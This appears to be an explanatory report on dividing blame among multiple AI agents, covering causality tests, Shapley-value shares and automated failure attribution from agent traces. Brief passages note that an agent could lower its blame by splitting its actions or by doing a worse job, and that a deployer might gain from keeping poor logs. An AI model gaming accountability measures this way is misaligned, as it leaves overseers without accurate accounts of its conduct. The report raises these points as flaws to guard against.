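The amount of blame depends on whose beliefs the investigator uses. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers people with high blood pressure. The blame is zero given what the doctor knew, but high given what the doctor would have known after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. If C had a tool for checking the current load and never called it, it is fairer to judge C by what it would have believed after calling it.

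Suppose instead that C goes last and the system warns it that demand is already 20 units over capacity. C's degree of blame for the overload is zero because the overload has already happened, just as Suzy has none for a bottle that was broken before she threw. But C knows that its own jobs will push unmet demand past 20 units, so its degree of blame for that outcome is 1. An investigator who asked only which agent overloaded the system would clear C, even though C was the one agent that should have waited.

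Even the degree of blame is narrower than blame in the ordinary sense. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the value of the alternatives, and they acknowledge that a moral judgement needs both. C's degree of blame would be the same if its jobs had been emergency scans that could not wait until the evening.

### Agents that react to one another

All these calculations assume that the other agents would have done the same thing regardless, which is doubtful for agents that watch the system and adjust. Suppose B has a backlog and sends as much as it can when it sees spare capacity. If A had stayed idle, B would have sent its full 50, and with C's 20 the load would have been 70. Then neither A nor any other agent passes the but-for test.

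The Halpern–Pearl definition gives the obvious answer, that A made the difference, by holding B at the 30 units it actually sent. But holding an action fixed can also identify strange causes. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard put an antidote in it. With the poisoning held fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even though there would have been no poison without the antidote.

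Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed a definition that takes account of the information each agent was acting on, and tested how much this matters in simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. In one version the players took 12 actions in total. In most of those games, the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition gave the wrong result for at least two of the 12 actions by their standard, and the but-for test did so for at least three. Correcting for this and a related fault changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% in total under one way of calculating them and up to 112% under another. The players, like many deployed agents, choose each move in light of the previous ones, though a card game is very different from a data centre. An investigator who uses a simple but-for calculation to assign blame among such agents could be badly wrong.

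They also want to stop agents from lowering their scores by splitting their work into more actions. In the shared-capacity example, A could easily do this by sending its 50 units as five jobs of 10, if an investigator treats each job as a separate action. Each job would then be decisive only if B were absent, so each would score 1/2, whereas A's single job of 50 scored 1 for the same overload.

### Contributions too small to notice

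Suppose 1,000 agents each send a tenth of a unit, for the same total of 100, and the system responds by slowing everybody down. Users find the delay intolerable, but none could detect any one agent's share of it. The developer of each agent can say that withdrawing it would have helped nobody.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the moral version of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns each of the thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers were plainly still acting wrongly, and concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it harms nobody by itself.

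Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replied that the case as described is impossible. A victim who feels nothing at the start and agony at the end must feel worse at some point, so at least one press makes a difference. Since nobody knows which press that will be, each torturer should consider the expected harm. The same reasoning works well for computer systems that fail in steps. If a system drops work in blocks of ten units, and an agent doesn't know how full the current block is, sending one more unit has a one-in-ten chance of losing ten, so the expected loss is one unit, the same as if the system dropped work one unit at a time.

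Julia Nefsky objected in the same year, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, that Kagan had not shown such a step must exist. "Painful" and "worse" have vague boundaries, so a victim who reports more pain after press 400 than after press 399 may be describing the same sensation differently. This part of the dispute matters less for AI agents than for pain, because a log can record a delay of a thousandth of a second that no user would notice.

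Expected harm is a less useful measure where the total is predictable. If a hundred agents each send one unit every morning to a server that crashes above 60, each developer can be nearly certain that withdrawing one agent would change nothing. Each agent's expected harm is close to zero, yet the server crashes daily. Under Parfit's principle, developers who know this still act wrongly. Nefsky's later view, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an action can help to bring about or prevent something without being decisive, as long as the result could still fail to occur because too few people act that way. On this view, withdrawing one agent helps if other developers might withdraw theirs.

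The excuse is much weaker when one company runs many of the agents. A developer that deploys 500 of the thousand copies has made one decision that sends 50 units, so under the but-for test it is in the same position as A.

### Harms that no single agent could prevent

A responsibility gap can remain even when it is clear who contributed, because some tests of responsibility require more than contribution. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave one such requirement its classic statement, that a person is morally responsible for an action "only if he could have done otherwise". In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) follow other AI researchers in interpreting this strictly, so that an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an option that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did.

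They illustrate this with factories beside a river in which 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish. If factory A dumps 20 kg and factory B dumps 10 kg, only A is responsible, because only A could have guaranteed the fish's survival. If each dumps 10 kg, both are responsible. If each dumps 20 kg, neither is responsible, even though this case involves the most pollution, because the other factory's 20 kg would have killed the fish anyway.

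In the shared-capacity example, the result of this test depends on the agents' limits. B and C may each send up to 50, so they could have overloaded the system even if A had stayed idle. No agent could have guaranteed that the system would cope, which leaves a responsibility gap. A could have done so by staying idle if B and C could send only their actual loads or nothing. With limits of 30, any one agent could have guaranteed this by staying idle, because the other two could send at most 60. Whoever set the limits at 50 also made it impossible to hold any single agent responsible in this sense.

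The test measures control and is of little use for judging fault. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop. The driver could have avoided the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have avoided it by braking, so the test assigns responsibility to the law-abiding driver.

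Voting can also create gaps. Suppose three agents review a software update for security, privacy and speed, and each finds a different serious fault. Two of the three are satisfied on every point, so a majority vote on each point approves an update that all three consider unacceptable. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call such gaps "responsibility voids". They use "fragmentation" for cases where different voters are responsible for different aspects of the result. Jiang and Naumov report that Braham and van Hees proved that if voters act simultaneously, a procedure of this kind can avoid both voids and fragmentation only by letting one voter decide everything. A company could do this by giving an orchestrator the final say, but it would lose much of the benefit of having three reviewers.

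Having the agents take turns is sometimes an easier way to close a responsibility gap. Suppose factories A and B hold 20 kg each, and B can see what A did before deciding. If A held back and B dumped anyway, B becomes responsible. But taking turns does not always help. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, but the governor might still have refused if the board had agreed. So neither could have guaranteed that an innocent prisoner would live, and the same is true if the governor decides first.

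For the remaining cases, Jiang and Naumov use higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. If A dumps its 20 kg first, the fish die whatever B does, and nobody is responsible at the first level. But A is second-order responsible, because it could have held back, and then B would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of *n* agents acts once, in turn and knowing the earlier moves, somebody is always responsible at some level up to *n*. They also prove that checking whether a given number of levels is enough becomes harder with each added level, so the check may be impractical for large groups.

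Suppose A, B and C act in turn, with limits of 50. Once A and B have sent 80 units, C cannot prevent the overload. B is second-order responsible because it could have sent 10 or fewer, which would have let C keep the total within 60. A is too, for the same reason. This is a weak reason to blame either of them, because A would have had to leave 40 units of its own work undone just so that another agent could be responsible later. Jiang and Naumov give a more persuasive example, in which nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair never assigned it to anyone, and the chair is responsible for the gap. Second-order responsibility is better suited to parties whose job is to assign work or set limits, such as an orchestrator or a capacity manager, than to A and B.

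### Does the Accountability Horizon theorem fit real systems?

The theorem in *The Accountability Horizon* concerns a gap that supposedly no assignment of responsibility can close. It rests on four requirements.

- An agent can be responsible only for outcomes that its actions affected.
- An agent's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
- At least one agent must have more than a trivial share.
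- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. Each AI agent has an autonomy score: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. According to the proof, nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 minus the lowest score in the loop. If a loop has three members and a lowest score of 0.7, each can take at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 10% unassigned. The shares add up to less than 100% once the lowest score passes 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest loop. For a loop of three, that is about 0.67.

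None of the paper's three worked examples crosses this threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175, a group of trading agents scores 0.621, and a government office has no feedback loop. A gap appears only when the trading agents are made more autonomous than in the original example. The paper also reports a perfectly sharp threshold across 3,000 randomly generated systems, but by its own account this checks only the model's internal consistency. The paper includes no autonomy scores from deployed systems.

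The foresight requirement is the hardest to accept. Suppose three human operators each know that their combined work has a 10% chance of overloading a system, and go ahead. If the system overloads, their shares of responsibility can total at most 30%, leaving 70% unassigned, even though no AI is involved and they knowingly took the risk. Most people would hold a driver who ran a red light fully responsible for a resulting crash, even if the chance of a crash was one in a hundred. Combined with the demand that shares add up to 100%, the requirement leaves some responsibility unassigned after almost any unlikely accident.

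An operator can also foresee an outcome without being able to predict what any particular agent will do. If a system overloads on 95 mornings in 100, for example, its operator can expect an overload tomorrow. A formula in the paper's appendix accounts for how common the outcome is, but the limit used in the main proof does not. For common outcomes, therefore, the proof does not establish that limit, and the theorem is unsupported.

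Finally, the theorem concerns outcomes that only the members of the loop can affect. Real systems have people outside the loop who chose the model, connected the agents and set their limits. The shared-capacity example has no feedback loop between a person and an agent, so the theorem does not apply to it. Even with a human supervisor reacting to the agents all morning, the engineer who set three limits of 50 would still have affected the outcome and could have foreseen it.

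## How can the harm be divided into shares?

The best-known way to divide a harm into shares that add up to the whole is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. An investigator imagines the agents joining one at a time, records how much harm each one adds, and averages each agent's additions over every possible order. In the shared-capacity example, A's share of the 40 unserved units is 18.33, B's is 13.33 and C's is 8.33. These shares measure contribution, not fault, and they depend on which parties the investigator includes and what alternative behaviour the investigator compares each party's behaviour with.

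### Calculating the Shapley value

A coalition is any group of agents, from none to all of them. The investigator needs a function, *v*, that gives the harm each coalition would have caused if the other agents had stayed idle. No agent can overload the system alone, so *v*(A), *v*(B) and *v*(C) are all 0. A and B together send 80 units, 20 more than the system can serve, so *v*(AB) = 20. Similarly, *v*(AC) = 10, *v*(BC) = 0 and *v*(ABC) = 40.

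Three agents can join in six orders. If A joins first, it adds no harm. If B joins next, the load reaches 80 and B adds 20 unserved units. C then adds the last 20.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 18.33 | 13.33 | 8.33 |

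The order in which the agents actually arrived does not affect their shares. If that order alone determined the shares, and A happened to come first, A would owe nothing for the largest load. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

For *n* agents, the general formula is:

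share of *i* = the sum, over every coalition *S* that excludes *i*, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*, and the part in the first brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For A, that fraction is 1/6 when only B comes before A, 1/6 when only C does and 1/3 when both do, so A's share is 20/6 + 10/6 + 40/3 = 18.33. Twenty agents can form more than a million coalitions, so in large systems investigators have to estimate the shares.

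A quicker hand calculation gives the same numbers. A and B together exceed the capacity by 20 units, so they take 10 each. A and C together exceed it by 10, so they take 5 each. The remaining 10 unserved units arise only when all three agents are active, so each takes a third of those. A's share is therefore 10 + 5 + 3.33 = 18.33 units.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it follows from four axioms.

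- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole harm.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition have equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition has a share of zero.
- Additivity: if the agents overload the system on Monday and again on Tuesday, each agent's share for the two days is the sum of its daily shares.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that this remains true even if an investigator applies the axioms only to the case at hand and to cases built from its coalitions, so the investigator need not accept them for every possible harm.

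Dividing the 40 units in proportion to the loads would be simpler and give A 20, B 12 and C 8. These figures are close to the Shapley shares here only because the harm grows with the load. If the harm is measured only by whether an overload occurred, *v* is 1 for AB, AC and ABC and 0 for every other group. The Shapley shares are then two thirds for A and one sixth each for B and C, even though B sent more than C.

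The Shapley value also works for overdetermined harm. If each agent sends 40 units, no agent is a but-for cause of the overload, but each has a Shapley share of one third. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, use it this way to measure how much each wrongdoer contributed.

### Who counts as a player

The shares depend heavily on which parties, called "players" in game theory, the investigator includes. Suppose the investigator adds the operator who set the limits at 50. Limits of 20 would have kept the total load within 60, so *v* is now 0 for every coalition without the operator, and a coalition with the operator has the value its other members had before. The shares are then 12.5 for the operator, 12.5 for A, 9.17 for B and 5.83 for C. The operator and A have equal shares because removing either one would have prevented all of the harm.

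A's share has fallen by almost a third, although A did what it did before. Adding a supervisor who had to approve the limits would reduce A's share further. The operator, the supervisor and A would each have 9.5, B would have 7 and C would have 4.5. If the operator and the supervisor work for the same firm, the firm's total rises from 12.5 to 19 just because two people had to sign. An investigator can avoid this by treating the firm as one player.

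The same problem affects firms that run several agents. If A's deployer had split the work between two agents sending 25 units each, their combined share would have been 20 instead of 18.33. If B and C belonged to one deployer and counted as one player, that deployer's share would be 20 instead of 21.67. Counting firms makes sense for dividing a bill, because firms pay it, but an engineer who wants to know which program to change would find it more useful to count agents.

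### What each agent is compared with

To calculate *v*, the investigator must also decide what the agents outside a coalition would have done. *MACIE* (2025), which proposes a tool for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, has the outside agents follow a "baseline policy". The calculations above use a baseline of zero for A, B and C.

Suppose the baseline is instead 20 units each, a third of the capacity. The system is then full when every agent sends its baseline amount, so every extra unit goes unserved. A's share is 30, B's is 10 and C's is 0. Most people would probably consider this division fairer if each agent had a right to a third of the capacity. But nobody had given the agents that right, and their actual limits allowed them to send far more.

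*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, in which everyone outside the coalition does whatever makes the harm least likely. In its example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in snow, one heading west and the other north. When braking, the westbound vehicle has a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the northbound vehicle has a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash.

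If both vehicles had braked, they would have crashed only if both slid, with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the northbound vehicle had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.6, and if only the westbound one had, it would have been 0.2. The westbound vehicle's failure to brake therefore adds 0.48 if counted first (from 0.12 to 0.6) and 0.8 if counted second (from 0.2 to 1), an average of 0.64. The northbound vehicle's failure adds 0.08 if counted first and 0.4 if counted second, an average of 0.24.

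The vehicle that was better able to stop has the larger share. This is reasonable if the difference was due to luck, since braking would have achieved more for the westbound vehicle. It is harder to accept if the northbound vehicle slid more because its owner had neglected the tyres. With tyres as good as the westbound vehicle's, its share would have been 0.48, so the neglect halved its share. An investigator could correct for this by using a well-maintained vehicle as the baseline.

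The two shares add up to 0.88, because Mu and Najib assign the unavoidable 0.12 to nobody. If both vehicles brake and still crash, both shares are zero. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) also attribute part of an outcome to something other than the agents. They simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one run the treatment failed, and they estimated that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden one of the assistant's recommendations. They attributed 45.6% of the override's effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition. They used the Shapley value to divide only the agents' part.

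Mu and Najib then ask how agents would behave if they took responsibility into account. Each vehicle tries to maximise its expected reward minus its weighted share of responsibility. With a weight of 10, they find an equilibrium, in which neither vehicle could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The westbound vehicle then brakes with probability 0.42 and the northbound one with probability 0.625.

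These probabilities are doubtful because the formulas behind them give the westbound vehicle no responsibility whether or not it brakes, which conflicts with its earlier share of 0.64. In the example, the westbound vehicle gains 3 from braking or 2 from not braking, and loses 3 in a crash. The northbound vehicle gains 1 from braking or 3 from not braking, and loses 1 in a crash. Under the earlier definition of responsibility, the westbound vehicle would always brake, since it gains more by braking and a crash becomes less likely.

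The northbound vehicle would never brake. It gains 2 by not braking, and because the westbound vehicle is already braking, this raises the chance of a crash only from 0.12 to 0.20. Its share is therefore 0.08 and its penalty is 0.8. The multiplier would have to exceed 24 for it to brake. So agents that care about their shares may still behave carelessly when another agent's caution has made the harm unlikely.

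### Alternatives to the Shapley value

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several ways to score agents that work towards a common goal. They start from how much loss each group of agents could have prevented by acting as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before. In the shared-capacity example, any two agents could have prevented all 40 unserved units. Their main alternatives to the Shapley value are:

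- Marginal contribution, which is the loss that the agent could have prevented by itself. In this example it equals the agent's but-for effect.
- The Banzhaf index, which averages an agent's added effect over all coalitions with equal weight, whereas the Shapley value averages over orders.
- Average participation, their own proposal. It divides the loss that each group could have prevented equally among the members who can make a difference in at least one coalition, and then averages over all the groups.

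In the shared-capacity example, these methods give the following scores.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 18.33 | 13.33 | 8.33 | 40 |
| Banzhaf index | 17.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Average participation | 13.33 | 11.90 | 10.48 | 35.71 |

All four rank the agents in the same order, but only the Shapley shares add up to the harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider assigning as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have prevented. Here that rule permits more than one division, since an investigator could assign all 40 units to A, or 20 each to B and C.

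Every score in the table also assumes that the goal is to leave no work unserved. If the goal were to serve as much work as possible, the agents would bear no responsibility, because the system served 60 units, the most it could have served.

The methods differ more when agents have to coordinate. In one of the researchers' tests, four agents moved along a graph with an upper and a lower level. They gained a point at each step if enough of them chose the lower level and lost a point if not. All four always chose the upper level. When one agent choosing the lower level would have been enough, marginal contribution assigned the entire loss to each agent, so the shares added up to four times the loss. When at least two had to move, no agent could have prevented the loss alone, so marginal contribution assigned no blame to anyone, while the Banzhaf scores added up to more than the loss.

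The Shapley shares always added up to exactly the loss. The average participation scores never exceeded it, but they shrank as the task required more coordination. When all four agents have to move, this formula assigns only one fifteenth of the loss, so a team whose members all had to cooperate and didn't would receive hardly any blame.

The Shapley value did worse in a test of whether an agent's blame falls when it performs better. Two agents steered a single character across a grid with hazards. One chose the moves, and the other could override them for a small penalty. The overriding agent used a model of its partner to learn when to step in, and the researchers varied the accuracy of that model. The agent performed best when the model was accurate, so its blame should have been lowest then. Marginal contribution and average participation gave that result, but the Shapley value and the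 Banzhaf index did not, so the agent could have lowered its Shapley share by doing a worse job.

This would be a serious flaw if developers trained agents to minimise their shares. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes training language model agents with Shapley-style credit and blame.

### Why no method satisfies every requirement

Triantafyllou and colleagues call the missing property performance monotonicity. It requires that an agent's blame not rise when only that agent changes its behaviour and the change leaves the group at least as well off. They prove that no method can combine this property with efficiency, symmetry and invariance (their name for the null player axiom).

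The proof needs only two agents with three options each. In one example, a service has failed, and fully restoring it is worth 2. Each agent can do nothing, apply a quick patch or carry out a full repair. The patch is worth only 0.9 and stops the other agent's full repair from working.

Suppose both agents do nothing. The loss is 2 and either agent could have prevented all of it, so efficiency and symmetry require a share of 1 each. Now suppose one agent applies the patch while the other still does nothing, and the loss falls to 1.1. The idle agent can no longer improve anything, so invariance requires that it receive no blame. By efficiency, the agent that applied the patch must then bear the whole 1.1. Its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it cut the loss by almost half.

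The higher figure is defensible as a measure of contribution. By applying the patch, the agent took away its partner's chance to repair the service, and so became the only one that could have prevented the remaining loss. But the figure is perverse as a penalty, because the agent would have been blamed less for doing nothing.

An investigator therefore has to decide which requirement to give up. Marginal contribution gives up efficiency. It assigns each agent a blame of 2 when both are idle, which adds up to twice the loss, and assigns the patching agent 1.1 after the patch. Average participation weakens both efficiency and performance monotonicity. It assigns each agent 1 when both are idle and the patching agent 0.73 after the patch, which leaves 0.37 of the loss unassigned. It guarantees that an agent's blame will not rise when the agent performs better, but only while the same agents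 are able to make a difference.

The objection does not always apply. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that Shapley shares give injurers optimal incentives in its model, essentially because the victim receives full compensation.

### Incomplete records

Investigators often don't know exactly how each agent behaved. Suppose part of C's log is missing, and C's load could have been from 10 to 30 units. C's Shapley share could then be from 3.33 to 13.33. A's could be from 13.33 to 23.33, even though A's log is complete, because the harm A adds depends on what C sent. B's share is 13.33 in every case.

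The simplest approach is to make a best estimate of each agent's behaviour and calculate the shares from it. In tests by Triantafyllou and colleagues, this typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. They propose a safeguard based on the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The investigator calculates each agent's share under every plausible version of events and uses the lowest. In the example, A's and B's shares would each be 13.33 units and C's would be 3.33. These add up to 30, so if C sent 20 units, 10 of the 40 unserved units remain unassigned.

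A less cautious method assumes the version of events in which the group as a whole performed best. This keeps the total blame from being too high, but an individual agent can still receive too much. In the tests, the cautious method never assigned an agent too much blame, though it assigned less as the uncertainty grew. It was also slower, taking about 92 seconds for four agents compared with about two for the simple estimate.

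Average participation stayed closest to the scores it would have given with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more of the loss. Marginal contribution assigned no blame even when uncertainty was fairly low. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that assigning too little blame is also harmful, because agents that expect to escape blame have less reason to behave well. A deployer might even benefit from keeping poor logs, unless the investigator makes an exception when the deployer is at fault for the missing records.

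### Are Shapley shares fair?

*MACIE* describes an agent's Shapley value as its "fair contribution", and Mu and Najib classify efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom as fairness properties. The shares are fair in that equal contributions lead to equal shares, but that does not make them a fair way to assign blame. If C goes last and ignores the system's warning, it alone is to blame, but its share is still the smallest, 8.33, because *v* depends only on the loads.

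Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, one driver obeyed the law but would probably have avoided a collision by speeding. Another ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision. A method that considers only outcomes assigns more blame to the driver who obeyed the law.

An investigator can account for fault by comparing what happened with what would have happened if every agent had acted reasonably. In the case of the ignored warning, A and B would still have sent 50 and 30 units, but C would have waited until the evening. C's share is therefore 20 units, and nobody is assigned the other 20 unserved units because they would have gone unserved anyway. This seems the best way to assign blame, but the investigator must decide who was at fault before calculating the shares.

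Another option is to give the agents different weights. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to a two-step process in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. The process divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In *How to Share Joint Liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2024) show that no group of wrongdoers can object to a judgment based on weighted shares of this kind.

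Suppose C's weight is 3 because it ignored the warning, while A and B each have a weight of 1. A and B still split equally the 20 units that they cause without C. C takes three quarters of the 10 units that it causes with A, and three fifths of the 10 that need all three agents. The shares become 14.5 for A, 12 for B and 13.5 for C. C's share cannot exceed 20, however large its weight, because C had no part in the other 20 units. A and B must bear those 20 units even if neither did anything wrong, because the shares must add up to the whole harm. The mathematics does not determine how large C's weight should be.

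Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, include beliefs and costs in *v*. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake where the fish die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Everyone expects the others to overfish, so everyone does. No fisherman believes that holding back would help, so each has almost no individual blame, but the group could perhaps have prevented the harm by agreeing on fines. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure each group's blame by how much it could have reduced the probability of the harm, less an allowance for the cost of doing so. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members.

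Suppose the three deployers in the shared-capacity example believed that an overload was 90% likely and that a shared timetable would cut the risk to 10%. Suppose also that the cost of a timetable reduces their blame by a tenth. The group's blame is then the 0.8 reduction in risk multiplied by 0.9, or 0.72. If the timetable works only when all three take part, each deployer's blame is 0.24, however much work its agent sent. If the deployers had no way to contact one another, the group's blame would be close to zero.

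Friedenberg and Halpern's measure can also assign different blame to people who acted identically. In one example, a seven-member committee rejects a bill that everyone wanted to pass. Two members have the same beliefs and both vote against it, but switching would have been easier for one of them. Her blame is 0.120, and the other's is 0.073. A member with the same beliefs who votes for the bill still has a blame of 0.022, because she could have helped to put pressure on the rest. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that their definition omits how far someone departed from legal norms, so a court could not use it to determine who broke the law.

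Collective blame may also be impossible to divide. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient has a definite share of it. Some harms caused by AI agents are like this, such as when a reader identifies patients by combining one agent's hospital admission dates with another's accident reports. Each agent's Shapley share is one half because the harm required both disclosures. An equal split might be a workable way to divide the cost of compensation, but it doesn't help decide which agent should have withheld its data.

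## Can the responsible agents be identified from the records of real systems?

Investigators can sometimes identify the responsible agents from a system's records. When one agent's mistake ruins a joint task, recent language models can usually identify the right agent, though they find the exact step in only a quarter to a half of cases. When harm builds up from acceptable actions, there may be no mistake to find. Investigators can still measure each agent's contribution, but they need a simulation they can rerun or a formula for the harm. They also need to know whose agents were involved.

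### Asking a language model what went wrong

In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the trace of a failed run (the agents' messages, tool calls and actions) and names the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When. It contains 184 failures by 127 teams of agents that had tried to answer difficult questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the traces. In each, they identified the "decisive error", meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is the but-for test, except that the action must be a mistake and only the earliest mistake that passes counts. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their first labels, and the three settled those by discussion.

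Zhang and colleagues tried three methods.

- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it notices.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then divides that half again, until one step is left.

GPT-4o identified the responsible agent most often when it read the whole record at once (53.5% correct), and the right step most often when it went step by step (14.2%). On the shorter traces, the all-at-once method found the right step less often than random guessing would have. The verdicts were more useful when pooled across many failures. For one hand-built team, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault.

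Newer models do much better, especially at finding the step. The table compares GPT-4o's best results with those that Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. All figures are percentages. The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
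|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of the three methods | 54 | 26 | 55 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

The differences between the newer models' scores mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short traces and 28 long ones, so one long trace would change a score by 3.6 percentage points.

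Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of seven small open models. When prompted directly, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified the right step in at most 14% of the short traces, but a probe of its activations identified it in 48%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers.

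There is some reason to doubt this. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a similar probe on another Qwen model. It found 78% of the errors that researchers had planted in traces but only 31% of the errors that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 55% of the agents' own errors. Who&When has no planted errors, but a probe trained on its labels could still learn where mistakes usually occur without learning to recognize them.

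Planted errors can also make a test far too easy. In one set of 311 traces that Xu and Gao examined, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error, so someone could have found the error 99.7% of the time by choosing the last step with any reasoning, without reading what it said. Models trained on those traces scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

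Many of the remaining failures are hard to explain because the traces are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent produced but omits much of what it was given. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from these records. The paper's own dataset contains 220 failed runs and includes the agents' inputs. GPT-4o used tools to look through these fuller traces and found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%.

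Letting the model test its guesses raised these figures to 66.7% and 33.3%. It proposed up to three suspect steps, replayed the run up to each one, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake and examined the next three steps. This test shows whether the agent's behaviour improves soon afterwards, but not whether the whole task would have succeeded.

### When no step was a mistake

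The shared-capacity example has no decisive error, because none of the three agents made a mistake. A model that had to name one agent would probably choose A, but this would only identify the agent that sent the most.

Chen and colleagues assign responsibility to the agent whose step first makes failure inevitable, whether or not that step was a mistake. If A, B and C act in that order, the overload becomes inevitable when B brings the total to 80, so B is responsible. If the order is A, C, B, it becomes inevitable when C brings the total to 70, so C is responsible. A is responsible in the other four orders. Responsibility therefore depends on the order in which the agents act. Across all six orders, A is responsible four times and B and C once each, which matches their Shapley shares of the overload, but a trace records only one order. If the agents act at the same moment, the definition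 does not apply, because it assumes that they take turns.

Chen and colleagues make a sensible exception for agents whose job is to check the others. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it, they attribute the failure to the verifier, because the team could still have recovered up to that point. By the same reasoning, a component meant to refuse excess work would be responsible for letting 100 units through. The original example had no such component, so no step in the trace could be attributed to one.

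Newer research does not always assume a single culprit, but it mostly still assumes that someone made a mistake. *CoLFA* (2026) looks for the earliest erroneous step that decided the failure. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents and steps to be responsible, as long as each was faulty. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, combine Shapley values with a causal graph of the agents' performance, but acknowledge that their approach is limited when agents form complex feedback loops or fail collaboratively.

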